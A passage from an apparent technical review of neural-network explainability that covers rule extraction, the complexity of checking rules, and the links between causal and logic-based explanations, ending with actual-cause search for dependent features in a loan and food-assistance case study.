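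Geng and colleagues also applied NeuroLogic to DistilBERT, a transformer with six layers and 66 million parameters that labels tweets as angry, joyful, optimistic or sad. The 114 rules extracted from the last layer had about four to six conditions each and were 80.58% accurate, compared with 80.59% for the network. Rules from the first layer were only 38.92% accurate.

The near-perfect match is less impressive because the rules' conditions concern units in the last layer, after almost all of the network's computation. To express the rules in words, the team intervened on tweets by masking a word and checking whether a rule stopped applying. The top rule for sadness became conditions such as "sad" at the end of a tweet or "lost" after the subject. The version in words detected sad tweets with an F1 score of 0.499. F1 combines the share of sad tweets found with the share of detections that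 are right, and 1 is perfect. This was better than the 0.297 of an existing list of sad words, but it suggests that putting the rules into words lost much of what the network does.

### From single explanations to general rules

In *From Abductive Explanations to Global Logical Rules for Node Classification in SGCs*, Cavalcante and Rocha (2026) build general rules from proofs about single cases. The rules explain a graph network, which classifies each item using its own features and those of its neighbours. Cora, the best-known of their test sets, has 2,708 scientific papers linked by citations. The network assigns each paper to one of seven topics, based on which of 1,433 words occur in it and in papers up to two citations away.

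This network is linear (each topic's score is a weighted sum of those words), so the deletion algorithm can quickly find an abductive explanation for every paper. On Cora, half the explanations contain 32 or fewer word occurrences, but the longest contains 2,426. The method then records which words each explanation uses and how many citations away they are, but not which neighbouring paper they came from. A decision tree learns from these records to predict which topic the network assigns.

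The resulting 77 rules matched the network's output on 90.7% of test papers. The rival method in *LOGICXGNN* (Geng, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) reached 78.6% with 318 rules. On Citeseer, another citation dataset, the first method scored 83.5% with 72 rules and the rival scored 76.6% with 445.

These figures need some caution because applying a rule to a new paper requires that paper's abductive explanation. To find it, one must first run the network and then select words that support the topic it predicted. The rules' input therefore contains information about the answer they are supposed to predict, and they can't be applied from the paper's words alone. Cavalcante and Rocha also acknowledge that the proofs for single papers don't extend to the general rules. Even those proofs cover only removing words, not adding new ones.

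A related problem is that researchers may measure fidelity on something other than what users see. *LOGICXGNN* gives the example of GraphTrail, which explains networks that classify molecules. GraphTrail's fidelity on one dataset was 66% when measured with the abstract concepts it uses internally. But users see these concepts as drawings of molecular fragments, and none of the fragments was chemically valid. Geng, Zhao and colleagues therefore measure fidelity on the final explanations, and report that their method beats earlier ones by more than 20% on average by this measure.

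### Networks designed to be read as formulas

Another way to avoid these gaps is to build a network that is itself a formula. *Łukasiewicz Neural Networks Extended* (Leandro, 2026) uses weights of −1, 0 and 1 and limits every unit's output to the range from 0 to 1. A unit that adds two inputs with a bias of 0 then computes "or", and one with a bias of −1 computes "and". The applicant network could have one unit for "experience or reference" and another that combines the result with the degree. A reader could then read "degree and (experience or reference)" from the weights.

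Training such networks is difficult because ordinary training doesn't produce whole-number weights. Leandro used six datasets to compare three ways of forcing the weights to be whole numbers. The best single result was a two-feature formula with 97.2% accuracy on MONK-3, a classic test problem. The same training method averaged 71% on that problem over ten attempts, and between 57% and 67% on the other five datasets. MONK-3 was the only dataset that yielded a formula without approximation. The paper also reports a heart disease formula with 85% accuracy, but this is hard to reconcile with its results table, where the method that produced the formula averaged 60% with no variation between attempts.

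*Learning Programs as Neural Networks for Generalization and Reuse* (2026) went further for problems about graphs. One of its networks learned to tell whether a path of at most six steps connects two points. The paper extracted the network's formula and proved that it is equivalent to the intended definition for every finite graph of the permitted kind, assuming exact arithmetic. The proof establishes both correctness and coverage, but it relies on an exact definition of the task, which doesn't exist for tasks such as recognizing sad tweets.

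### How hard it is to check a rule

Wurm proves that checking whether a rule holds for a network of ReLU units is co-NP-complete. Barceló and colleagues had shown the same for checking whether fixing the values of certain yes/no features forces the output. Wurm's result covers numerical inputs and propositional, oblique and M-of-N rules.

The proof starts from 3SAT, a standard NP-hard problem. It asks whether any choice of true and false satisfies a list of clauses, each with three parts, such as "a or b or not c". Wurm turns the list into a network with one input between 0 and 1 for each letter:

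1. For each letter with input x, one hidden unit computes 2x − 1 and stands for "true", and another computes 1 − 2x and stands for "false". Results below 0 become 0, so the two are never positive together.
2. For each clause, a unit adds up the three matching values and limits the total to 1. The total is 0 if none of the three parts is even partly true.
3. The output unit adds up all the clause units, subtracts one less than the number of clauses, and replaces a negative result with 0. It reaches 1 only if every clause unit is at 1.

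The rule to check is "if all inputs are between 0 and 1, the output is less than 1". A choice that satisfies every clause would break this rule. Conversely, any input that breaks the rule gives such a choice, because each clause must then have at least one positive part. A fast method for checking rules would therefore also solve 3SAT quickly.

The result also shows that a rule's failure is quick to verify. Someone who claims that a rule fails can state which hidden units are active at the exception. The network is linear across all inputs that activate exactly those units, so a standard method for linear inequalities can confirm that an exception exists.

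Researchers tried to verify extracted rules in the 1990s, although Wurm writes that nobody had previously tried. Zilke and colleagues cite Thrun's validity interval analysis, which finds provably correct rules. Craven and Shavlik note that this method can check an M-of-N rule against a network. According to *Bern2Edge* (2026), the method passes ranges of activity through the network, much like the bounds in the previous section.

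For small networks, a modern solver could still check each rule with one query, and high fidelity on test inputs can't replace that check. If a rule set agrees with a network on all 300 randomly chosen test inputs, we can be 95% confident that it disagrees on less than about 1% of inputs from the same source. But that 1% could include every case that matters to an auditor, and we learn nothing about inputs from other sources.

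Wurm proves that no finite set of propositional, oblique and M-of-N rules can fully determine a ReLU network's numerical output unless that output is constant. If the output varies, there is always a small region where its values could be rearranged without breaking any rule. The proof doesn't apply to outputs chosen from a finite list of classes, which is why one short rule set can describe every decision of the applicant network.

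### When two features always coincide

Suppose the applicants in the employer's records have a reference exactly when they have experience. The records then contain only four kinds of applicant: (0,0,0), (0,1,1), (1,0,0) and (1,1,1). The network accepts only the last. The rule "Accept if degree and reference, otherwise reject" matches the network on all four, so its fidelity is 100%.

The network accepts (1,1,0), so the applicant (1,1,1) would still be accepted if she lost her reference, but someone who reads this rule would expect her to be rejected. The network does accept every applicant that the rule accepts. The error is in "otherwise reject", and it would be hard to spot in a longer list.

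Fidelity also can't distinguish between networks that use different features. Imagine a second network that ignores references and accepts anyone with a degree and experience. Both networks reject everyone without a degree, so the table shows only applicants who have one:

| Applicant | In the records? | Applicant network | Second network | Extracted rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1,0,0) | Yes | reject | reject | reject |
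| (1,0,1) | No | accept | reject | accept |
| (1,1,0) | No | accept | accept | reject |
| (1,1,1) | Yes | accept | accept | accept |

The rule has perfect fidelity to both networks, although the second never uses the reference. Intervening on (1,1,1) to remove the reference alone changes neither decision, but removing experience alone makes only the second network reject her.

On the other hand, a rule set can show a network's general policy, such as rejecting everyone without a degree. An auditor looking for an unlawful hiring policy needs that kind of statement. Even a full list of the causes of this applicant's acceptance, including joint causes such as {experience, reference}, reveals little about the general policy. The auditor could collect the causes of thousands of decisions, but would still have to find the pattern in them.

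### How defenders of extraction can reply

It is reasonable to defend the rules as a forecast, since a forecast only needs to describe the people who actually apply. If experience and references continue to coincide, the flawed rule will never make a wrong prediction. This defence fails when someone uses the rules as advice, or when former employers stop writing references.

A stronger reply is that extraction doesn't have to rely on the records. TREPAN chooses each feature's value separately when it generates new inputs. If half of all applicants have experience, about half the inputs generated at the top of the tree would have either experience or a reference but not both. Running the network on these inputs is a series of interventions and would expose the flawed rule. However, Craven and Shavlik measured fidelity on ordinary test examples, where the flawed rule and a correct one would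 both score 100%, although the flawed rule scores 87.5% on all eight possible applicants.

Access to the hidden units doesn't solve the problem by itself. DeepRED and xDNN(ASP) learn their trees from the activity that the training examples produce. In network A, the second hidden unit would be 2 for everyone with experience and a reference and 0 for everyone else. A tree could predict this value equally well from either feature, so it wouldn't need to include both. The weights do show that the unit uses both features, since each has a weight of 1. Zilke and colleagues mention an older eclectic method, MofN, that looks for connections with similar weights and so could group the two features correctly.

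If a network is small enough for a solver to check, defenders can also use counterexamples to repair the rules. The solver would confirm "accept if degree and reference" but refute "otherwise reject" with the applicant (1,1,0), who has a degree and experience but no reference. Adding "accept if degree and experience" makes the rules correct for all eight applicants. *Learning Programs as Neural Networks for Generalization and Reuse* used counterexamples similarly to improve the networks themselves. This raised the number of exactly correct results in 10 attempts from 5 to 8 on one task and from 2 to 5 on another.

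## When causal and logic-based explanations are the same

The pairs {degree, experience} and {degree, reference} explain the applicant's acceptance under three definitions: Halpern's explanations over all eight contexts, ReX's sufficient explanations, and abductive explanations. Similarly, {degree} and {experience, reference} are the actual causes, necessary explanations and contrastive explanations of her acceptance. Kelly and Chockler prove that some of these matches hold for every classifier with independent features. Others hold here only because the applicant network is monotonic and has yes/no features. The paper's lemmas don't always distinguish between these two cases.

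### A classifier as a causal model

Kelly and Chockler translate a classification problem into a causal model as follows:

- Each feature becomes a variable with the same possible values.
- The output becomes a variable whose values are the classes and whose equation is the classifier.
- Each input becomes a context, which gives every feature its value in that input.
- The set K contains all these contexts, one for each possible input.

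The model has two levels, and its features are independent. The classifier must use at least two classes, because no change to the features could alter a constant output.

For images, the same paper mostly uses a narrower model. Each pixel's variable is 1 if the pixel is visible and 0 if it is masked, and the output shows only whether the image keeps its original class. "All contexts" then means all partly masked versions of one photo, a tiny fraction of all possible images. If K also includes the results of every masking function that can give each pixel its own replacement value, it covers every possible image, and the two models agree.

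### Forcing the output over all inputs

Let x be the input to explain and S a set of features. The causal condition for sufficiency is that, in every context in K, setting S to its values in x produces x's class. The logical condition is that every input that agrees with x on S gets x's class. They are equivalent for the following reasons:

1. Suppose the logical condition holds. Start from any context and set S to its values in x. The other features stay as they were, because the features are independent. The result is an input that agrees with x on S, so it gets x's class.
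2. Suppose the causal condition holds. Take any input that agrees with x on S. This input is itself one of the contexts in K, and setting S to its values in x changes nothing, so the input already gets x's class.
3. The same sets therefore meet both conditions, so the minimal sets are the same too.

A minimal set that is sufficient over all possible inputs is an abductive explanation. For example, setting degree and experience to 1 turns all eight applicants into either (1,1,0) or (1,1,1). These are also the only two inputs a solver must rule out as counterexamples.

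Kelly and Chockler also say that sufficient explanations over a set of contexts K are the same as Halpern's explanations, which require some member to be part of an actual cause. Chockler and Halpern's theorem proves this when K contains every input, but the two can differ for a smaller K. For example, if K contains only the applicant's own form, the minimal sufficient set is empty, because the network accepts this form without any intervention. Halpern's definition can't return the empty set, which has no member that could be part of a cause. It gives {degree}, {experience} and {reference} as three separate explanations.

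### Changing the output of one input

We can show that actual causes match contrastive explanations by checking conditions AC1 to AC3 in turn. AC1 holds automatically because we are asking about the input's own feature values and class. Contingencies make no difference when features are independent, so AC2 means that some new values for a set Y change the output while all other features stay the same, which is exactly the condition for a contrastive explanation. AC3 then selects the minimal sets.

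Contingencies do matter when the variables affect one another. Liu, Shao and Liao (*Beyond But-for Test*, 2026) need contingencies to find the causes of an argument's acceptance in a debate where rejecting one argument can make another acceptable again. Features that depend on one another also need separate treatment.

The proof also depends on how we read AC3. As Kelly and Chockler word it, a change is compared only with smaller parts of that same change. Suppose a lender refuses an applicant who needs 10 more points, and salary and savings can each add 0, 5 or 10. Adding 5 to both secures the loan, but adding 5 to only one doesn't. On a literal reading, {salary, savings} is an actual cause of the refusal. But adding 10 points to salary alone also works, so the pair isn't a contrastive explanation. Actual causes and contrastive explanations match only on the stricter reading, in which no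 smaller set of features can change the output, whatever values those features take. For yes/no features the two readings agree, because each feature has only one other value.

### When the masked input is the one to explain

Kelly and Chockler's lemma on contrastive explanations also equates them with single-context sufficient explanations, the kind ReX searches for. This seems wrong for the applicant, whose sufficient and contrastive explanations are different sets.

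The lemma does hold if we explain a different decision, the rejection of the blank form (0,0,0):

| Starting input | Minimal sets whose change reverses the decision |
|---|---|
| (1,1,1), accepted | {degree}; {experience, reference} |
| (0,0,0), rejected | {degree, experience}; {degree, reference} |

Revealing features on a blank form is the same as changing them from 0 to 1. A sufficient explanation of the original input is therefore a contrastive explanation of the fully masked one. Chockler and colleagues prove this result for images, showing that a set of pixels is a single-context explanation exactly when masking those pixels is an actual cause of the fully masked image not getting the original class. They assume that the fully masked image has a different class, since otherwise there would be nothing to explain.

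Kelly and Chockler's proof mixes the two starting points, checking AC1 on the original image, where every pixel is visible, and AC2 on the masked one. For the original image, the right counterpart of a contrastive explanation is a necessary explanation, and a caption in their paper uses "contrastive" and "necessary" for the same set of pixels. The two match exactly only if the masking value is the only alternative to each feature's actual value, because the usual definition, which *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) gives, lets the features of a contrastive explanation take any value.

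The match also depends on the output variable. If a network labels an all-black image "night sky", revealing a few pixels of a cat photo might change the label to "dog". That would explain why the label is no longer "night sky", but it wouldn't restore "cat". The two kinds of explanation match for images because the model's output records only whether the original class has returned.

### One masking value is not enough

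Sufficient explanations from a single masking value can differ from abductive ones. Consider a network with three yes/no features that accepts if a = 1 and b = c. It accepts the input (1,1,1). With 0 as the masking value, the fully masked input is (0,0,0), which the network rejects. Revealing a gives (1,0,0), which the network accepts because b and c are still equal. The only sufficient explanation is therefore {a}.

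But a = 1 doesn't force acceptance, because the network rejects (1,0,1). Fixing a and b isn't enough, since c could still differ from b, and fixing a and c leaves b free to differ from c. Fixing b and c isn't enough either, because the network rejects (0,1,1). The only abductive explanation is therefore {a, b, c}. Changing any one feature of (1,1,1) leads to rejection, so the contrastive explanations are {a}, {b} and {c}. The set {a} is even a complete explanation in Kelly and Chockler's sense, because the network accepts when only a is visible and rejects when only a is masked.

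Other fully masked inputs give other answers:

| Fully masked input | Network's answer | Minimal sets that give acceptance when revealed |
|---|---|---|
| (0,0,0) or (0,1,1) | reject | {a} |
| (0,0,1) | reject | {a, b} |
| (0,1,0) | reject | {a, c} |
| (1,0,1) | reject | {b} |
| (1,1,0) | reject | {c} |
| (1,0,0) or (1,1,1) | accept | empty set |
| All eight at once | | {a, b, c} |

The rows use the same definition of sufficiency and differ only in the set of contexts. Whether a causal explanation is also an abductive one therefore depends on which contexts it covers.

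This network also shows that one of Kelly and Chockler's lemmas has its inclusion reversed. Under the printed lemma, each sufficient explanation over a set of contexts that includes the fully masked input is contained in some single-context explanation. Here, that would put {a, b, c} inside {a}. In fact, each multi-context explanation contains a single-context one, because a set that works in every context also works in the fully masked one, and removing unnecessary features from it leaves a single-context explanation.

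Another of their lemmas is that, for every classifier, a multi-context explanation shares a feature with every necessary explanation. This holds only if the set of contexts, K, is large enough. For example, if K contains only (0,0,0), then {a} is a sufficient explanation over K and {b} is a necessary one, but they share no features. If K contains every input, the lemma follows from the hitting-set relationship between abductive and contrastive explanations.

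Even the corrected inclusion doesn't guarantee that a given single-context explanation is part of an abductive one. Suppose another network accepts if p and q are both 1, or if they are both 0 and r is 1. For the input (1,1,1), the only abductive explanation is {p, q}. With 0 as the masking value, {p, q} is a sufficient explanation, but so is {r}, because the network accepts (0,0,1). A program that returned {r} would have found a feature that doesn't affect the decision while p and q are both 1. The tennis player's shorts, which are enough to produce the label "racket" on a black background, could be a similar case.

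For a monotonic classifier with two classes, one fully masked input is enough to make causal and abductive explanations the same, if it is the input least favourable to the decision being explained. To explain an acceptance, we should mask with the lowest values, which is why ReX's method gives the abductive explanations for (1,1,1). To explain a rejection, we should mask with the highest values. For example, the applicant network rejects (1,0,0). Masking with 0 gives the empty set, because the network also rejects the blank form. Masking with 1 gives {experience, reference}, which is the abductive explanation.

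### How hard it is to check an exact explanation

Checking a single-context explanation is a co-NP problem, because one smaller set that also restores the class is enough to refute minimality. To show that it is as hard as any problem in co-NP, Chockler and colleagues start from a formula and ask whether it is false for every choice of values. They build a classifier that outputs 1 when exactly one of these statements is true:

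- The formula is true.
- All features are 1.

When masked features are set to 0, the set of all features is a minimal explanation exactly when the formula is always false. If the formula is always false, the output is 1 only when every feature is revealed, so the full set is a minimal explanation. If the formula is true when all features are 1, revealing every feature gives 0, so the full set is not an explanation. If the formula is true for some other choice of values, revealing a smaller set gives 1, so the full set is not minimal.

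Kelly and Chockler claim that explanations over many contexts, and therefore abductive explanations, are also co-NP-complete to check. They argue that one can refute a proposed explanation by naming either a context where it fails or a smaller set that also works. But a smaller set is a quick refutation only if we can quickly confirm that it works in every context in K. We can do so if K is a short list, but if K contains every possible input, confirming it is co-NP-complete.

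Checking an abductive explanation over all inputs involves two tasks. The first is to show that the set of features forces the predicted class, which is a co-NP problem because one counterexample refutes it. The second is to show that the set is minimal. This is an NP problem because it can be proved with one counterexample for each feature, found by freeing only that feature. Problems that combine an NP condition with a co-NP one form the complexity class D^P. Izza and Marques-Silva (2021), in *On Explaining Random Forests with SAT*, prove that checking an abductive explanation is D^P-complete for random forests, which classify by a majority vote of decision trees.

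Their proof starts from a list of n alternatives, such as "(a and b) or (b and not c)". They build one tree for each alternative and add n − 1 trees that always output yes, so a single true alternative produces a majority. The result also applies to neural networks, which can do the same with one ReLU unit per alternative. Kelly and Chockler's claim about abductive explanations is therefore true only if NP and co-NP are the same class, which most researchers doubt.

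Checking an actual cause is also D^P-complete in general. Chockler and colleagues point out that the problem drops to co-NP in a two-level model with yes/no variables. Each variable has only one other value, so a single run tests a proposed change. When features have many values, checking also requires a search for new values that work.

The same paper says that computing a pixel's responsibility takes roughly log n calls to an NP solver, where n is the number of pixels. The proof uses a binary search, testing at each step whether an explanation of a given size exists. It relies on the theorem about checking a given set, but finding a minimal set that contains a particular pixel looks harder than checking a set already given, so this part of the proof seems to have a gap.

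### The same match in fault diagnosis

Engineers face a similar problem when they look for faulty components. In consistency-based diagnosis, which Ray Reiter introduced in 1987, a diagnosis is a set of components whose failure would explain why a system isn't behaving as designed. Leopoldo Bertossi connects this method to actual causes in *Reconciling Consistency-Based Diagnosis with Actual-Causality-Based Explanations*.

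One of his examples is a circuit with an "and" gate that feeds an "or" gate. The "or" gate's other input is 1, so the circuit should output 1, but it outputs 0. Assuming that the "or" gate is broken removes the contradiction, but assuming that only the "and" gate is broken does not, because a working "or" gate would still output 1. The minimal diagnosis is therefore the "or" gate alone.

To explain a classifier, Bertossi treats its output as the fault and its features as the components. For the applicant, we pretend that the network should have rejected her and ask which entries on her form could be wrong. If a wrong entry can have any value, the minimal diagnoses are {degree} and {experience, reference}, which are her contrastive explanations. Diagnosis also uses conflicts, which are sets of components that can't all be working. Here, a conflict is a set of entries that can't all be right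 if the network rejects her, so the minimal conflicts are her abductive explanations. Reiter's diagnoses are minimal hitting sets of the conflicts, and *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026) traces the relationship between abductive and contrastive explanations back to his work.

Bertossi's contingencies are the further changes that a feature needs in order to reverse the decision, whereas AC2 holds variables at their actual values. A feature's responsibility is 1/(1 + k), where k is the smallest number of further changes it needs. The applicant's degree therefore scores 1 and each of the other features scores 1/2, the same as under the procedure that Chockler and colleagues describe for ReX.

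According to Bertossi, in models where adding components to a diagnosis always gives another diagnosis, a component is a cause in his sense exactly when it belongs to a minimal diagnosis. But adding components can undo a diagnosis in his classifiers, where each change flips a feature to its opposite value. In the network with p, q and r, flipping p and q leaves the acceptance in place, but flipping r as well reverses it. This makes r a cause with a responsibility of 1/3, although it belongs to no contrastive explanation, because flipping p alone is enough to reverse the acceptance.

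### Necessity, possibility and unknown classifiers

Modal logic, the logic of what must be true and what could be true, can express both kinds of explanation in one language. Liu and Lorini (2022), in *Logics for Binary-input Classifiers and Their Explanations*, use an operator [X] that means "for every input with the same values for the features in X". Its counterpart ⟨X⟩ means "for some input with the same values for the features in X". If F is the set of all features, the two basic conditions become:

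- S forces acceptance: [S] accept.
- Changing Y can lead to rejection: ⟨F without Y⟩ reject.

The minimal sets S and Y that meet these conditions are the abductive and contrastive explanations of an acceptance. Liu and Lorini's formula for abductive explanations appears to contain a misprint. For minimality, it requires a counterexample after removing some feature, while the accompanying text correctly requires one for every feature. Under the printed formula, the applicant's three features together would count as an explanation, because removing the degree allows a rejection. *ExplAIner* (2026) similarly provides a query language for requesting abductive and contrastive explanations of a model.

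Liu and Lorini describe a black box as a set of classifiers that fit everything the user knows. In their example, a conference accepts an anonymous paper that is significant and original but not clear. The user knows that the classifier follows one of two rules:

- Accept anonymous papers that are original or clear.
- Accept anonymous papers that are significant.

Under the first rule, the explanation is that the paper is original and anonymous; under the second, that it is significant and anonymous. The user knows that the classifier accepts the paper and that an abductive explanation exists, but doesn't know of any set that is an abductive explanation under both rules.

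The user does know that being significant, original and anonymous is enough for acceptance, since both rules accept any such paper. The user doesn't know which of these properties is unnecessary. Running the classifier on an anonymous, original paper that is neither significant nor clear would settle this, because only the first rule accepts it. Real users have far more than two candidate rules, and each run eliminates only those whose answer differs from the classifier's.

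### What the programs guarantee

Kelly and Chockler say that causal explanations share all the formal properties of logic-based ones, require no assumptions about the network, and are efficient to compute with black-box access. No single kind of explanation in the paper has all these advantages. A sufficient explanation over all inputs is an abductive explanation, so it has the same formal properties but is equally hard to compute. Their program is fast because it tests few contexts.

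For a photo of 224 by 224 pixels, the program tests at most about 100,000 masked versions. These tests show that revealing only the returned pixels preserves the class and that masking only those pixels changes it. They don't show that the set is minimal or that the pixels would preserve the class against other backgrounds. For the network that accepts if a = 1 and b = c, the program would stop at {a} if a came first in the ranking.

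Cooper and Amgoud (2024), in *Abductive Explanations of Classifiers under Constraints*, describe a property called coherence, which non-abductive explanations can lack. Explanations are coherent if no input can fit the explanations of two different classes. Suppose a program classifies a mouse as a mammal because it gives milk, and an eagle as a non-mammal because it lays eggs. A platypus fits both explanations, so they are incoherent. Abductive explanations are always coherent, because an input that fitted explanations of two different classes would have to be assigned both classes.

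Explanations based on one masking value can be incoherent. With 0 as the masking value, "a = 1" explains why the network accepts (1,1,1). The explanation for rejecting (1,0,1) is empty, because the network already rejects the fully masked input. Every input fits an empty explanation, so (1,0,1) fits both the explanation for acceptance and the explanation for rejection.

Kelly and Chockler prove one property that doesn't depend on the number of contexts. If someone shifts all the pixel values by a constant and adjusts the network's first layer to compensate, the explanations stay the same. The masking value must shift too, because the old value would now represent a different colour.

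Logic-based explanations can give up their guarantee for speed in the same way. Cooper and Amgoud define explanations that must hold only for a sample of inputs. With m inputs and n features, checking that a set is sufficient takes on the order of m × n steps, and finding an explanation takes on the order of m × n². This method needs only black-box access, whereas an exact check of a black box would require running it on every relevant input.

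Their example is a classifier with four features that accepts an input if the first two are 1 or the last two are 1. In a sample of six inputs, every input whose first feature is 1 is accepted, so that feature alone explains the acceptance of (1,1,1,1). But the classifier rejects (1,0,0,0), which is not in the sample. Cooper and Amgoud prove that explanations from samples can also be incoherent. Both causal and logic-based explanations can therefore rely on either proof or sampling, and a user comparing two tools needs to know which inputs each one covers.

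Testing more backgrounds can make ReX's explanations more reliable. In the network with a, b and c, the two fully masked inputs (0,0,1) and (0,1,0) are enough to rule out every set except {a, b, c}, but a user would need to know the rule already to know which two to choose. If a background changes the class, the visible pixels don't force it. Even after a thousand backgrounds leave the class unchanged, the next one could change it, unless the user knows that the network is monotonic and has tested the least favourable background.

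## Features that depend on one another

The equivalences in the previous section assume that changing one feature does not change the others. This is often false of the people and things the features describe. Someone who loses a job also spends less, and a patient who develops one condition may develop others because of it. If a causal model includes such links, the causes of a network's output can differ from its contrastive explanations, and the contingency in the definition of an actual cause begins to matter.

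### Why a bank rated one borrower as high risk

In *Computing Actual Causes for Neural Network Predictions under Structured Causal Inputs*, Strobel, Azeem and Leue (2026) describe a bank whose network estimates the risk that a borrower will default. The bank rates a borrower as high risk if the score is at least 0.5. The network reads five yes/no features, three of which depend on others:

- High expenses = high income
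- Negative cashflow = high expenses and no high income
- Unsecured exposure = negative cashflow and no guarantor

Outside factors determine income and whether there is a guarantor. They can also make a borrower an exception to any of the three rules, in which case the feature that rule determines takes the opposite value.

The borrower in the main example has a high income, high expenses, negative cashflow, no unsecured exposure and no guarantor. This makes her an exception to the second and third rules. The network gives her a score of 0.66.

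| Intervention | High income | High expenses | Negative cashflow | Unsecured exposure | Guarantor | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | high risk |
| Expenses ← 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | low risk |
| Cashflow ← 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | high risk |
| Cashflow ← 0, exposure ← 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | low risk |

Lowering her expenses brings the score down to 0.41, so {high expenses} is an actual cause. Ending the negative cashflow isn't enough by itself, because her exposure then changes from 0 to 1 and keeps the rating high. If we hold exposure at its actual value of 0, the rating falls. {Negative cashflow} is therefore the only other actual cause, with exposure as its contingency.

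Better cashflow oddly leaves the borrower with unsecured exposure because of how the model handles exceptions. The third rule predicts exposure for this borrower, but she has none, so the model treats her as an exception. If her cashflow improves, the rule predicts no exposure, and the model again assigns her the opposite. A model in which some outside factor protects her from exposure would fit the same facts, but her exposure would stay at 0 when her cashflow improved. Negative cashflow would then be a but-for cause, with no need for a contingency.

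The only minimal set of features that guarantees the high-risk rating is {negative cashflow, high expenses}, the union of the two causes. Strobel and colleagues argue that this set is less informative because it doesn't reveal that changing either feature alone could change the rating. But anyone who knows that it is the only such set can infer this, because the hitting-set relationship then makes each of its two features a contrastive explanation by itself. Treating the features as independent would therefore give the same two sets for this borrower. The causal model also shows that lower expenses would still change the rating if her other features were allowed to change in response, while better cashflow would not.

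### When the links change the causes

The difference is larger for a second borrower. He has high expenses, unsecured exposure and a guarantor, but neither a high income nor negative cashflow. The network also rates him as high risk.

| Treatment of the features | Causes of the rating |
|---|---|
| Independent | {income, expenses}; {income, exposure}; {expenses, exposure} |
| Linked by the equations | {income}; {expenses, exposure}, with cashflow held fixed |

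If the features are independent, no single change is enough to lower the rating. In the causal model, raising his income also lowers his expenses, because he is an exception to the first rule. The two changes together lower the rating, so his low income is a cause by itself.

If changing a set of features changes the output while all other features stay fixed, the set still satisfies AC2 when the features are linked, because the contingency may include every other feature. The set may no longer be minimal, though, because changing some of its features may now change the others. Every cause under independence therefore contains a cause under the causal model, as in all three pairs in the table.

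### Testing many contingencies at once

To find every cause by brute force, a program has to try each set of features with each possible contingency. The algorithm from Strobel and colleagues, CausEx, avoids most of these runs by calculating bounds on the score for whole groups of contingencies:

1. Take a set of features, starting with the smallest sets, and change their values. Skip any set that contains a cause already found.
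2. For each remaining feature, leave open whether it follows its equation or keeps its actual value. Its range covers both possibilities.
3. Pass these ranges through the causal equations and then through the layers of the network, to get a range for the score.
4. If the whole range is at or above 0.5, discard the group. If the whole range is below 0.5, the set is a cause. Otherwise, choose an open feature and split the group in two, one in which the feature follows its equation and one in which it keeps its actual value. Then repeat step 3 for each.

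To pass ranges through the equations, the program replaces "a and b" with a × b, and "not a" with 1 − a. These formulas are correct when every value is 0 or 1, and they also work for values in between. For the network, the program uses the same arithmetic as the bounds in the section on abductive explanations.

Suppose the program changes the first borrower's income to 0. Expenses, cashflow and exposure could then each be 0 or 1, and the score could be anywhere from 0.08 to 1.00. Two rounds of splitting produce four groups, all high risk. Together they cover the 16 possible contingencies, so income is not a cause by itself. Adding a guarantor initially gives an overly wide range of 0.35 to 0.83, which leaves the rating uncertain. After one split, both groups are high risk.

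Strobel and colleagues prove that CausEx finds every actual cause and a smallest contingency for each. Each feature can be changed, held fixed or left to follow its equation, so 28 features give about 23 trillion (3^28) combinations. CausEx gains speed by settling large groups of these combinations early, but in the worst case it is no faster than brute force.

### How far the search scales

The main tests used random causal models and a trained network with 480 hidden units. A set counted as a cause if changing it could move the score by more than 0.3. Each number of variables had nine runs, limited to three minutes each.

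CausEx finished every run with up to 28 variables, and its median time at 28 was 34.5 seconds. A third of its runs timed out at 30 variables, and all of them did at 34. Brute force finished every run with up to 20 variables but none with 22 or more. At 20 variables, it took a median of 92 seconds, compared with 5.8 for CausEx. The two methods found the same causes whenever both finished.

The other two rivals did worse on large models. One, from *Searching for Actual Causes*, extends the most promising interventions one variable at a time, scoring each by how close it comes to changing the outcome. A variant starts with the direct causes of the outcome and works backwards. These methods can handle random outcomes and variables with many values, which CausEx can't, but they may miss causes when they keep only the best candidates. In the tests by Strobel and colleagues, this rival was the fastest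 for up to 10 variables but finished no runs with 16 or more. The other rival, which encodes the search as an optimization problem with whole-number variables, finished no runs on models with 10 or more variables.

*Tracing Actual Causes with Counterfactual Witness Maps* (Woydt, Kersting and colleagues, 2026) introduces TrAC, which instead starts from the changed outcome and works back through the equations to find which combinations of values could have produced it. TrAC can then check a proposed cause and contingency by looking for a match among these combinations, without trying each alternative value separately. It finds every actual cause, and its definitions allow more than two values per variable, but in tests it was practical only up to 15 variables. CausEx, published three months earlier, was already guaranteed to find every actual cause in yes/no models, although Woydt and colleagues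 write that no complete method existed before theirs.

Strobel and colleagues also ran CausEx with all links between the features removed. It then reported 59% more causes, which were 20% larger on average. These included only 33% of the true minimal causes. Most of the reported sets (74.3%) changed the output in the real causal model but were larger than necessary.

### Errors in food assistance

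The team's case study concerns the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program, which helps people in the United States buy food. Officials review a sample of cases for errors in the original decisions. The researchers trained a network to predict which cases contain errors, so that reviewers could check those first, then asked why it flagged particular households.

The network takes 20 yes/no features as input. Ten come from the household's records, such as whether it has an elderly member or whether it has a disabled member. The other ten follow from these under federal rules, such as whether it has "an elderly or disabled member". A search that treats all 20 as independent can change "elderly member" to yes while leaving "elderly or disabled member" at no, which is impossible for a real household.

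The flagged households in the test data had only 11 different combinations of features. CausEx took about 4.6 seconds to explain each one, while brute force took a median of 43 seconds. CausEx found a median of 23 causes per household. When it did not account for the links between features, the median rose to 50, and one household had 475 causes.

The paper calls 167 of the 1,118 causes found under independence (14.9%) "spurious" because the change no longer removed the flag once the program recalculated the features that depend on it. But a set can fail this test and still be an actual cause, because the test doesn't hold any features fixed. The first borrower's negative cashflow would fail the test, although Strobel and colleagues count it as one of her two causes. The 14.9% is therefore better read as the share of changes that would not have removed the flag if the other features had responded.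 That is still a serious problem for anyone who uses the explanations as advice.

The network was a weak predictor. It classified 62.8% of the test cases correctly, while always giving the more common answer would have been correct for 60.3%. This doesn't affect the comparison between search methods, but it means that explaining the network's output reveals little about why errors occur. The causal model also leaves out deductions, state waivers and special households.

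A caseworker can't act directly on some of the causes CausEx names. It may name "eligible", for example, but a household's eligibility changes only when something that determines it changes. Nobody has shown that a list of 23 causes helps a reviewer.

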